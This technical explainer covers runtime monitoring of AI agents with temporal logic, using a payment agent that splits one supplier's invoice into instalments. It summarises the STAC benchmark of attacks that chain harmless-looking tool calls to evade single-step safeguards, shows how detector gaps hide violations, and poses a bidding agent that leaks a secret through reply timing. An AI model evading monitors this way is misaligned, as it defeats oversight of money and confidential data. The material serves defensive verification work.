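# Grounding long-horizon temporal-logic rules in what an AI agent can observe

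## What a temporal rule is and how it meets an agent's observations

Temporal logic is a branch of formal logic that deals with the order and timing of events. A rule in temporal logic divides sequences of events into those that comply and those that do not. Two examples are "the agent pays no supplier before a person approves it" and "the company eventually pays every invoice". Computer scientists have written such rules for software since 1977. Researchers now write them for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things such as send emails, edit files and move money. A program called a monitor reads a record of the agent's actions and reports whether the agent has broken the rule.

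Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, year after year, without a person looking at each transfer. The company's one limit is that a supplier that no person has approved may receive at most €10,000 in any 30 days, however the agent splits the payments.

Suppose that Northgate, an unapproved supplier, sends an invoice for €10,500 and asks for instalments. The agent pays €4,000 on day 3, €3,500 on day 12 and €3,000 on day 24. The two largest payments total €7,500, which is under the limit, but all three total €10,500 within 22 days, which breaks the rule. If the agent had paid the last instalment on day 33 instead, it would have complied, because no 30-day period would contain all three payments.

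A safeguard that inspects one tool call at a time will miss this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguards, which refuse any transfer above a threshold, restrict the agent to a list of tools, or ask the user before a deletion. Some of these systems keep a memory, and a programmer could make one add up Northgate's payments, but the code would have to be written again for the next application. In STAC, a benchmark of 483 recorded attacks on agents, each attack exploits this gap by chaining calls that look harmless individually, and the reported success rates are above 90%.

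The payment example is close to practice. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a first live pilot in which agents start and complete approved invoice payments on suppliers' websites. Demand is less certain. *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that small businesses showed more interest in AI that tracks their bills than in AI that pays them.

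An agent in this position has standing authority, meaning a person gives permission once and the agent uses it many times without asking again. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, writes that today's payment infrastructure assumes a human at the checkout and offers limited support for authority delegated to software. A person approving every transfer might notice Northgate's name recurring. Without that person, a program has to keep the running total, and research has so far done little to address totals that build up slowly. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

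### From log to trace

A monitor reads a log of recorded messages, tool calls, tool results and sensor readings, so it can detect a payment or an approval only through those records. The log that Kekatos and colleagues use excludes the model's internal reasoning, so their rules constrain only what the agent does.

Temporal logic cannot work on raw log entries either. It needs atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. Four will do for Northgate:

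- *invoice*: an invoice from Northgate arrived.
- *paid*: the agent paid Northgate.
- *approved*: a person approved Northgate.
- *over*: Northgate, still unapproved, has received more than €10,000 in the last 30 days.

The trace lists, for each step, the propositions that are true. Say the invoice arrives on day 1 and a manager approves Northgate on day 26, two days too late. The trace then has five steps:

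{*invoice*}, {*paid*}, {*paid*}, {*paid*, *over*}, {*approved*}

A labelling function turns the log into the trace. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines it as a map $L:(I\times O)^+\to 2^{\mathcal P}$. It takes a non-empty history of inputs $I$ to the agent and outputs $O$ from it, and returns the subset of the propositions $\mathcal P$ that hold now. In the simplest case, such as *paid*, only the latest entry matters, but *over* also depends on earlier payments. In practice the labelling function is a set of detectors, one for each proposition, each of which can be a few lines of code, a trained classifier or a language model.

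The detector for *over* does all the arithmetic in this example and gives the logic only one fact, whether the total has passed the limit. This is a workaround, since plain temporal logic cannot express sums. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same point about error rates over a rolling window.

Kekatos and colleagues applied this kind of translation to the STAC attacks. One log contains four tool calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation for a deletion, and the deletion. Their program drops the first two, which change nothing, and translates the others into an approval followed by a destructive action. This trace satisfies a rule that requires an approval before every destructive action, so the monitor raises no alarm. In another log, the agent exports data without any approval, and the monitor raises an alarm.

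Someone also has to decide what counts as one step. A single call can make several propositions true at once, as the third instalment does with *paid* and *over*. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, require that these all belong to the same step. If the software sends them to the monitor as separate steps, the extra steps make every time limit in the rule inaccurate, and no error message appears.

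### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds rules out of propositions, the ordinary connectives "not" ($\neg$), "or" ($\vee$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "if … then" ($\to$), and four temporal operators:

- $\mathsf X\,\varphi$, "next": $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi$, "until": $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.
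- $\mathsf F\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathsf G\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.

Only the first two are basic. "Eventually $\varphi$" abbreviates $\mathit{true}\;\mathsf U\;\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" abbreviates $\neg\mathsf F\,\neg\varphi$. The exact meaning, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give it, refers to an infinite trace $w=a_1a_2a_3\ldots$, where each $a_i$ is the set of propositions true at step $i$ (they number the steps from zero):

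- $w,i\models p$ if and only if $p\in a_i$
- $w,i\models \mathsf X\,\varphi$ if and only if $w,i+1\models\varphi$
- $w,i\models \varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi$ if and only if there is a $k\ge i$ with $w,k\models\psi$, and $w,l\models\varphi$ for every $l$ with $i\le l<k$

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1.

The company's rule for Northgate is $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$. We can check it by hand by looking for *over* in each of the five sets in order. It is absent from the first three and present in the fourth, so the formula is false, and the approval at step 5 cannot change that.

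A stricter company might want no payment before approval and write $\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf U\;\mathit{approved}$. Here *approved* first holds at step 5, so *paid* must be false at steps 1 to 4. It is true at step 2, so the formula is false. "Until" also requires that approval eventually happens, so the formula is false on a trace where nobody ever approves Northgate and the agent never pays it, even though nothing bad has happened. To allow this case, the company should add an alternative: $(\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf U\;\mathit{approved})\vee\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{paid}$.

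### Violated, satisfied, undecided

The definitions above need an infinite trace, and a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues deal with this by looking at every way the trace could go on. If no continuation satisfies the formula, the verdict is violated. If every continuation satisfies it, the verdict is satisfied. In all other cases it is undecided (their own word is "inconclusive"). On the Northgate trace, all three verdicts occur:

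| Formula | Plain reading | Verdict after step 5 | Settled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf X\,\mathit{paid}$ | The agent pays at step 2 | satisfied | step 2 |
| $\mathsf F\,\mathit{approved}$ | Somebody approves Northgate sooner or later | satisfied | step 5 |
| $\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf U\;\mathit{approved}$ | Somebody approves Northgate, and the agent pays nothing before that | violated | step 2 |
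| $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ | The agent never exceeds the limit | violated | step 4 |
| $\mathsf G(\mathit{invoice}\to\mathsf F\,\mathit{paid})$ | A payment follows every invoice sooner or later | undecided | never |

A monitor for a system that is still running needs more than two verdicts. On day 12, after the second instalment, the agent has kept to the limit. If the monitor could report only "satisfied" or "violated", it would have to report either a breach that has not happened or that the rule is satisfied, twelve days before the agent breaks it. Bauer and colleagues make the same argument using the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has started up properly. They argue that testers need to know whether the verdict is final or a violation is still possible.

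The limit $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ can come out as violated or undecided, but never as satisfied while the agent keeps running, since the next payment might break it. Logicians call it a safety property because every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The invoice rule in the last row is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate because the missing payment could still arrive, and a monitor for that rule will report "undecided" forever.

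Building the monitor is routine once the formula and the propositions exist. Bauer and colleagues automatically translate a formula into the smallest deterministic finite-state machine that outputs the right verdict after every step. The machine does not have to store the trace, and it reports a violation at the first step where one is certain. For $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ it has two states, "undecided" and "violated", and moves from the first to the second when *over* appears.

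After each step, TRAC, a monitor by Alamdari and colleagues, replaces the formula with what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For the invoice rule, the formula after step 1 is $\mathsf F\,\mathit{paid}\wedge\mathsf G(\mathit{invoice}\to\mathsf F\,\mathit{paid})$, because one payment is now due and the general rule still applies. After step 2, that payment is no longer due, so the formula returns to its original form. A person can read the remaining requirements at any moment, and the company can add or remove a rule without rebuilding a machine.

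A language model can read the whole log and judge whether the agent broke the rule, or it can only label events and leave the temporal reasoning to TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches. In their controlled experiments, the models acting as judges became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. Small models that labelled events for TRAC matched or beat much larger models acting as judges. These results are a good reason to use logic for the temporal part of a rule that spans 30 days of payments.

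### From program variables to free text

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic into computer science to prove programs correct. Earlier methods assumed that a program computes a result and stops, so they were of little use for an operating system, which is supposed to run indefinitely and answer each request as it comes. Pnueli used just two operators, "always" and "eventually", to write rules such as "the system eventually grants every request". The propositions described the values of a program's variables and the line it had reached, for example "if the program is at a division, the divisor is not zero". Anyone with access to the program's state can check whether that is true.

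The other two common formalisms also come from settings where propositions are easy to read. Signal temporal logic (STL) compares real-valued signals with fixed numbers and puts time limits on the operators. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* applies STL to simulated circuits. One rule in the paper requires a signal to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300.

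A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes as input the propositions that are true at each step and outputs rewards that depend on its current state, so it can reward a learning agent for a whole sequence of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses one to reward a simulated robot for fetching coffee and bringing it to an office without stepping on the decorations. The proposition "the robot has reached the coffee" is true exactly when the robot stands on the marked square.

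Some propositions about a payment agent are nearly as easy. If the agent calls a payment tool with a payee and an amount, the log contains both. But the manager's approval may be a line in an email: "Northgate look fine, go ahead once legal are happy." Whether that makes *approved* true is a matter of interpretation. Alamdari and colleagues identify this as the break from the older tradition, which assumed that propositions are fully observable and have a well-defined meaning. The usual solution is to have a language model interpret the text. In *MENTOR* (2026), a system that sits between an agent and its tools, one model converts the task description and free-text tool results into formal events, and a deterministic program then checks each tool call. TemporalGuard, which *SoK* describes, does something similar with conversation messages.

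The agent also acts in an open world, where, unlike in a program whose variables are all in its source code, events can occur that nobody listed when choosing the propositions. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to move money to Northgate, which include sending gift cards, settling Northgate's debt to a third company, and paying a second firm with the same owner. If the detector for *paid* covers only bank transfers, the trace records nothing at those steps.

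The true trace lists what happened, and the observed trace lists what the detectors report. The company cares about the true trace, but the monitor works on the observed one.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, models part of the gap with an observer who can see only some of the propositions, so each step is reduced to the visible ones. If $e$, "an error occurred", is invisible, then the sequences $\{p\}\{p,e\}\{p\}$ and $\{p\}\{p\}\{p\}$ look identical, and no monitor can tell them apart on that evidence. Later evidence sometimes helps. If an error always leads to a later visible event, the observer can work backwards from that event.

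Detectors produce a second kind of gap because they can also be wrong about things in plain view. Suppose the €3,500 instalment goes out through Northgate's website and the confirmation never reaches the log. The observed total is then €7,000, and the monitor reports "undecided" about a limit that the agent has already broken. The same happens if a detector mistakes the manager's conditional email for full approval. Other errors raise false alarms. A detector that counts the first transfer and its bank receipt as two payments reports a total of €11,500 on day 12, when Northgate has received €7,500. These errors can have simple causes. In the first version of their keyword detectors, Kekatos and colleagues used "ack" as a sign of approval, and it matched parts of the names of unrelated Slack tools.

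Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that no continuation could satisfy the rule after a "violated" verdict or break it after a "satisfied" verdict. Their proof assumes a perfect labelling function, one that assigns every relevant proposition and never a wrong one. Without that assumption, the theorem still holds for the observed trace but doesn't establish what happened to the money.

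The first difficulty in applying a temporal rule to an agent is fallible detection, and the second is the unbounded horizon. The payment agent runs indefinitely, so a detector that errs once in ten thousand log entries will keep making errors, and there is never a final verdict on rules like the one about invoices.

The third difficulty is dependence on context. The same €12,000 transfer is routine if Northgate has its approval and a breach if it does not, and the facts that decide this may be months back in the log or not in it at all. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues give a starker case. An agent planning medical evacuation flights for an army requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft over. Each call is admissible by itself, but the amended manifest puts ammunition on board, and carrying ammunition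 under a medical marking misuses the protective emblem. The manifest's cargo field still reads "cargo", and the ammunition appears only in the free-text description, so a monitor that checks only the structured fields will miss it.

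## Writing the forbidden outcome as a rule over a sequence of events

Most prohibitions start as a sentence, such as "never pay a supplier before somebody has approved the payment". A company seldom has to write the formula for that sentence from scratch. In the 1990s Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett collected a catalogue of standard rule shapes, known as specification patterns. According to *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024), they observed that most properties used in practice fit one of these patterns.

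### Standard patterns

A pattern combines a behaviour, such as "a payment never happens", with a scope, the stretch of the trace where the behaviour must hold. *Events in Property Patterns* lists five scopes: the whole trace, the part before an event $R$, the part after an event $Q$, the part between $Q$ and $R$, and the part after $Q$ until $R$.

An online catalogue, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, gives the formulas. Four of them cover much of what a company would want from its payment agent:

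| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of $P$ | $\mathsf G\,\neg P$ | The agent never exceeds the limit |
| $S$ precedes $P$ | $\neg P\;\mathsf W\;S$ | No payment to Northgate before approval |
| $S$ responds to $P$ | $\mathsf G(P\to\mathsf F\,S)$ | A payment follows every invoice |
| Absence of $P$ between $Q$ and $R$ | $\mathsf G((Q\wedge\neg R\wedge\mathsf F\,R)\to(\neg P\;\mathsf U\;R))$ | No payment between a change of bank details and the phone call that confirms it |

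The formula $p\;\mathsf W\;q$ ("$p$ weak until $q$") abbreviates $\mathsf G\,p\vee(p\;\mathsf U\;q)$, so it can hold even if $q$ never happens. Northgate's precedence rule is $\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf W\;\mathit{approved}$, which permits a payment in the same step as the approval. If one step can contain both, the company should write $\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf W\;(\mathit{approved}\wedge\neg\mathit{paid})$, which requires an approval at least one step before any payment.

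An "absence between" rule applies only if $R$ eventually happens, because its formula includes $\mathsf F\,R$. Suppose a fraudster emails the agent new bank details for Northgate, the agent pays into the new account the next day, and nobody ever makes the phone call. The agent has then complied with the rule. If somebody does call a week later, the monitor reports the violation only then, after the money is gone. The company instead needs the scope "after $Q$ until $R$", with the formula $\mathsf G((Q\wedge\neg R)\to(\neg P\;\mathsf W\;R))$. The agent breaks that rule at the step where it pays.

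The response pattern is also weaker than it looks, because it requires only that some payment follow each invoice. It does not match payments to invoices, so one payment after three invoices satisfies it.

Writing the rule this precisely helps only if a program evaluates the formula. Alamdari and colleagues asked language models to judge traces against seven temporal rules, each written in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached. None of the three versions reliably improved accuracy across models and rules.

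### Rewriting the rule after each step

TRAC, the monitor by Alamdari and colleagues, rewrites its formula after every step by a method called progression. Let $\sigma$ be the set of propositions true at the current step. The rewriting function $\mathrm{prg}$ replaces a proposition by *true* if it is in $\sigma$ and by *false* otherwise, and it leaves "and", "or" and "not" in place. The temporal operators follow these rules:

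$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{prg}(\mathsf X\,\varphi,\sigma)&=\varphi\\
\mathrm{prg}(\mathsf G\,\varphi,\sigma)&=\mathrm{prg}(\varphi,\sigma)\wedge\mathsf G\,\varphi\\
\mathrm{prg}(\mathsf F\,\varphi,\sigma)&=\mathrm{prg}(\varphi,\sigma)\vee\mathsf F\,\varphi\\
\mathrm{prg}(\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi,\sigma)&=\mathrm{prg}(\psi,\sigma)\vee\big(\mathrm{prg}(\varphi,\sigma)\wedge(\varphi\;\mathsf U\;\psi)\big)
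\end{aligned}$$

Weak until follows the same rule as until, with $\mathsf W$ in place of $\mathsf U$. Write $\alpha$ for the approval rule $\neg\mathit{paid}\;\mathsf W\;\mathit{approved}$ and run it on the Northgate trace:

- Step 1, {*invoice*}: there is no approval and no payment, so $\alpha$ becomes $\mathit{false}\vee(\mathit{true}\wedge\alpha)$, which is $\alpha$ again. The verdict is undecided.
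- Step 2, {*paid*}: there is still no approval, and now there is a payment, so $\alpha$ becomes $\mathit{false}\vee(\mathit{false}\wedge\alpha)$, which is *false*. The verdict is violated, on day 3.

If the manager had approved Northgate at step 2 instead, $\alpha$ would have become *true*, and no later event could break the rule.

Once the formula is *false*, it stays false, so TRAC reports no new violation for the instalments on days 12 and 24. A variant, TRAC with reset, restores the original formula after every final verdict so that it can detect repeat violations. On this trace it reports a violation at each of the three instalments. But resetting after a "satisfied" verdict causes a false alarm for a precedence rule. The approval on day 26 satisfies the rule and the monitor restarts, so it reports the next payment as a violation because no new approval came first.

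The company can avoid this by replacing *approved*, which meant "somebody gave approval at this step", with *cleared*, which means "Northgate has a valid approval now". The rule becomes $\mathsf G(\mathit{paid}\to\mathit{cleared})$, which works with resets and also covers an approval that the manager later withdraws. However, the detector now has to keep track of the approval, which the formula did before.

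Progression can also miss a verdict. Suppose the purchasing department requires $\mathsf F\,\mathit{paid}$ and the legal department requires $\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{paid}$. No trace satisfies both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But as long as the agent pays nothing, progression turns the combined formula into itself and TRAC reports "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an argument that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. That is plausible for a single rule but less so for rules written by several departments. Checking the rules for conflicts in advance solves the problem. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor for tool calls that does this for its library of rules.

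ContrAgent also splits each rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. If the company's approval service supplies invalid information, the monitor can report a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

### Measuring the distance to a violation

LTL orders steps but does not measure the days between them or how close the agent came to breaking a rule. STL measures both. For a signal $x$, the formula $\mathsf G_{[0,24]}(x\le 10{,}000)$ means that $x$ stays at or below 10,000 from day 0 to day 24.

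Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) gives the now common definition of robustness, a number $\rho$ that measures how far a signal is from changing the verdict. A positive value means that the signal satisfies the rule, and a negative one means that it breaks it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(x\le c,\,t)&=c-x(t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t)&=-\rho(\varphi,t)\\
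\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t)&=\min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t)&=\max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)\\
\rho(\mathsf G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

"Eventually" uses the maximum where "always" uses the minimum. For Northgate, let $x$ be the total in euros that it has received in the last 30 days, which a separate program has to compute:

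| Days | Total $x$ | Margin $10{,}000-x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 3–11 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 12–23 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 24 | 10,500 | −500 |

The robustness of the rule is the smallest margin, −500, so the agent broke the limit by €500. If the last instalment had been €2,400, the robustness would have been 100. The agent would have complied, but a manager who saw the number fall from 6,000 to 2,500 to 100 would have seen the agent approaching the limit, which a verdict of "undecided" does not show.

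This works because euros are a measured quantity, whereas there is no natural distance between an approved supplier and an unapproved one. If the company encodes approval as +1 and its absence as −1, and writes the full rule as "Northgate is approved or $x\le 10{,}000$", the robustness on day 24 is $\max(-1,-500)=-1$. The sign is right, but the size no longer reflects the €500. Using $+\infty$ and $-\infty$ instead restores the −500, but a rule made only of such propositions, like the approval rule, then always has a robustness of plus or minus infinity, which only distinguishes true from false.

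A classifier's confidence does not measure how close the agent came to breaking a rule. If a detector is 90% sure that an email is an approval, the 90% describes only the evidence that it is one. *ReasonSTL* (2026) similarly notes that a translation into STL has to get signals, physical units and numerical thresholds right, which LTL's symbolic propositions do not require. STL therefore suits rules about quantities, such as a payment total or a vehicle's speed, but adds little to a rule about who approved what.

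### The rule as a reward machine

A reward machine expresses the same kind of rule in a form that a learning agent can train on. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward machine by seven components: the propositions $\mathcal P$, finitely many states (together called $U$), two functions, and three states with special roles. $\delta^u:U\times 2^{\mathcal P}\to U$ gives the next state, and $\delta^r:U\times U\to\mathbb R$ gives the reward for moving from one state to another. The machine starts in $u_0$. It reaches the accepting state $u_A$ when the agent completes the task and the rejecting state $u_R$ when the agent fails beyond recovery.

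The approval rule needs only these three states. In $u_0$, Northgate is waiting for approval. If *approved* is true at a step, the machine moves to $u_A$ with a reward of 0. If *paid* is true and *approved* is not, it moves to $u_R$ with a reward of −1. Otherwise it stays in $u_0$ with a reward of 0. On the Northgate trace, it stays in $u_0$ at step 1 and moves to $u_R$ at step 2.

The machine's state serves as the agent's memory. A reward that depends on the history becomes one that depends only on the current situation and the machine's state, so standard reinforcement-learning algorithms apply, as Parac and colleagues point out. But an agent that receives a reward of 5 for settling an invoice early may learn to accept a penalty of −1 every time. The company can raise the penalty, but a violation would still only reduce the agent's total reward, while the formula $\alpha$ classifies it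 as forbidden whatever else the agent gains.

### Rules about every supplier

So far *paid* has meant "paid Northgate", but a real company has thousands of suppliers. If *paid* meant "paid some supplier" and *approved* meant "approved some supplier", the rule would allow the agent to pay Northgate after a manager had approved only a different supplier, Eastbrook. The trace would be {*approved*}, {*paid*}, which satisfies the rule. The approval and the payment must concern the same supplier, and these propositions don't record whether they do.

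LTL, STL and reward machines as defined above have no variables that range over suppliers, so each supplier needs its own propositions. With 2,000 suppliers, the approval rule takes 4,000 propositions and 2,000 copies of the formula, and a supplier that sends its first invoice tomorrow has no propositions or formula yet. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which translates English sentences into LTL, builds propositions this way by combining predicates with names, as in "deliver(apple, loading_dock)". One of its test systems, for traffic lights, has 4 predicates and 175 names. The paper leaves rules that cover all objects at once to future work.

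Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has such rules. Its basic statements take data as arguments, and it includes the quantifiers "for all" ($\forall$) and "there exists" ($\exists$). It also has operators for the past, such as $\mathsf O$, "once", which means that something holds now or held at some earlier step. One formula covers every supplier $s$ and every amount $a$:

$$\mathsf G\,\forall s\,\forall a.\;\big(\mathit{paid}(s,a)\to\mathsf O_{[0,365]}\,\mathit{approved}(s)\big)$$

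This formula means that whenever the agent pays a supplier, somebody has approved that supplier within the last 365 days. The variable $s$ appears on both sides of the arrow, so approving Eastbrook does not permit a payment to Northgate. A new supplier needs no new proposition, because its name is another value of $s$. David Basin, Felix Klaedtke and colleagues describe a monitor for a large part of this logic in *Monitoring Metric First-Order Temporal Properties* (2015). Such a monitor must store the approved suppliers and their approval dates, whereas an LTL monitor needs only a fixed number of states. Adding up the amounts $a$ requires more than quantifiers.

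ContrAgent takes a middle course by using small tests with parameters as its propositions, such as whether a field in a tool call equals a value the monitor stored earlier. Xiao and colleagues evaluate each test separately at each step, so the underlying logic remains propositional. The record of who has approval is kept in the monitor's stored data rather than in the formula. This is convenient, but someone who reads only the formula won't see the whole rule.

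Of these formalisms, MFOTL best fits a rule about approvals across all suppliers, because the written rule matches what the company means.

### Prohibitions that one trace cannot settle

Each of these formalisms applies to one trace at a time. That is enough for the Northgate limit, but some prohibitions depend on more than what happened in one run.

Suppose Northgate bids for a contract, and the agent must not reveal the highest price the company would accept. The agent never mentions this ceiling, but it replies within a minute if the ceiling is above Northgate's bid and takes a day if the ceiling is below it. Northgate can work out from the delay whether its bid is under the ceiling.

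No rule about single traces can forbid this leak without also forbidding innocent behaviour. An agent that always replies fast leaks nothing, and neither does one that always replies slowly. The first can produce the traces (high ceiling, fast) and (low ceiling, fast), and the second can produce (high ceiling, slow) and (low ceiling, slow). A rule that allows both agents must allow all four traces, so it also allows the leaking agent, which produces only (high ceiling, fast) and (low ceiling, slow).

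Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this kind in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it can relate a system's runs to each other. The bidding agent's rule is that any two runs that differ only in the ceiling must look the same to Northgate.

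A tester can expose the leak before deployment by running the agent twice with different ceilings. A monitor that watches only the live negotiation cannot detect it, because it has no second run to compare. Testing a language model takes more than two runs, because its outputs vary at random even when the ceiling stays the same.

Harm raises a related difficulty. Suppose the agent withholds a payment to Northgate for two months and Northgate goes out of business. On many accounts, whether the agent harmed Northgate depends on whether Northgate would have survived if the agent had paid on time, but the trace is the same in either case.

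Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson turn this comparison into a formula in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). They take an action $a$ in a situation $x$ with the outcome $y$, and compare it with a default action $\bar a$, such as paying on time:

$$h(a,x,y)=\int P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}\,dy^*$$

$U$ measures how good an outcome is, and $P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)$ is the probability that the default action would have led to $y^*$, given what did happen. The harm is the expected loss compared with the default, and cases where the default would have been worse count as zero.

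The main example is a disease that half of all untreated patients survive. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal, but only the second treatment kills people who would have lived without it. Statistics on who received which treatment and who survived do not distinguish the two treatments.

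In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern object to relying on a simple comparison. Northgate would also be better off if the agent paid it a bonus, but the agent does not harm Northgate by not paying one. For an action to count as harm, they require that it caused the outcome, under a formal definition of causation, and that the outcome is worse than a default level of well-being. Not paying a bonus is then not harm if the default doesn't include one, but somebody has to choose the default, and reasonable people may choose differently.

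Both definitions require a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, and a trace does not contain one. Someone who defines harm as being in a bad state, without comparing that state to an alternative, could write it as an ordinary rule over traces. For comparative definitions, the practical option is a substitute rule such as "pay every undisputed invoice within 60 days". The company should not present this as a rule against harm, because an agent can follow it and still do harm, or break it without harming anyone.

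### Having a language model write the formula

Few managers can write these formulas, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck for safe agents. On one benchmark they cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

Published accuracies for LTL range from under 10% to over 95%, depending on the test and the model. On academic benchmarks with short, regular formulas and placeholders for propositions, the system in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) matched the reference formula exactly in 94.5% to 96.7% of cases. Small models that run locally start with low accuracy. In *LTLGuard* (2026), Mistral-7B improved from 7.1% to 40.0% when a program enforced correct syntax and retrieved relevant examples.

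Current large models do much better. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, published in November, ran two current models once each on three sets of robot instructions. A program checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the intended one:

| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Their own small model |
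|---|---|---|---|
| Errands with places and objects not known in advance | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas with shapes absent from the training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Their own model answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence instead of writing text, and a fixed program assembles the answers into a formula. The formula is therefore always valid, though not always the intended one.

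Even 91% accuracy per rule is low for a set of rules. If errors are independent, a company with 20 rules would have all of them translated correctly about 15% of the time at 91% accuracy, and about 57% of the time at 97.2%.

Many of the errors come from the propositions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which the propositions must match the objects and actions of a given system. English and colleagues found that on this benchmark the older translator Lang2LTL got the operators right every time, but the complete formula only 38.8% to 73.6% of the time. Lang2LTL did worst in a warehouse, where the instructions and the system use different names for the same item. GinSign, which picks the action and then the objects from the system's own list, reached 93.4% to 98.3%. A payment agent faces the same problem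 when a manager writes "Northgate" and the accounts system lists a vendor number.

Models also have trouble translating permissions with exceptions, a form many company rules take. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. One requirement permits manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. The models tended to write "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which leaves open whether override is permitted when one of them does hold. The same mistake in a payment rule would be "if a supplier is cleared, the agent may pay it", which an agent can follow while also paying uncleared suppliers.

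*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) proposes an automatic check in which a model translates the formula back into English and a judge scores the logic and the time limits. The system withholds the formula if the score does not meet a calibrated threshold. It withheld one formula whose time window of 3 to 12 units covered the wrong part of the rule. But "if a supplier is cleared, the agent may pay it" sounds so much like the original sentence that a judge could easily accept it.

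*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) instead checks that every trace a generated formula allows is also allowed by a set of safety rules. If not, a model revises the formula using a counterexample. The paper reports no remaining violations of the safety rules, but somebody has to formalise those rules first, which is the original problem. Its example of a safety rule connects a right turn, a straight stretch and a left turn with plain "if … then", which relates facts within a single step and does not specify the order of the manoeuvres.

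An easier check requires no knowledge of logic. The manager writes a few short traces and marks each as allowed or forbidden, and a program runs the formula on them. One trace in which the agent pays an uncleared supplier is enough to expose the faulty permission rule.

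## Rules that count events or add up amounts

The limit on payments to Northgate depends on a running total, which so far the detector for *over* has calculated. Whether the rule itself can do the counting depends on what it has to count:

| Rule | LTL | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays Northgate at most three times | yes | yes |
| The agent starts a pump only after an odd number of valve toggles | no | yes |
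| The agent never pays out more from a client's account than came in | no | no |
| No unapproved supplier receives more than €10,000 in any 30 days | only for a fixed list of suppliers and amounts | only for a fixed list of suppliers and amounts |

### Fixed thresholds

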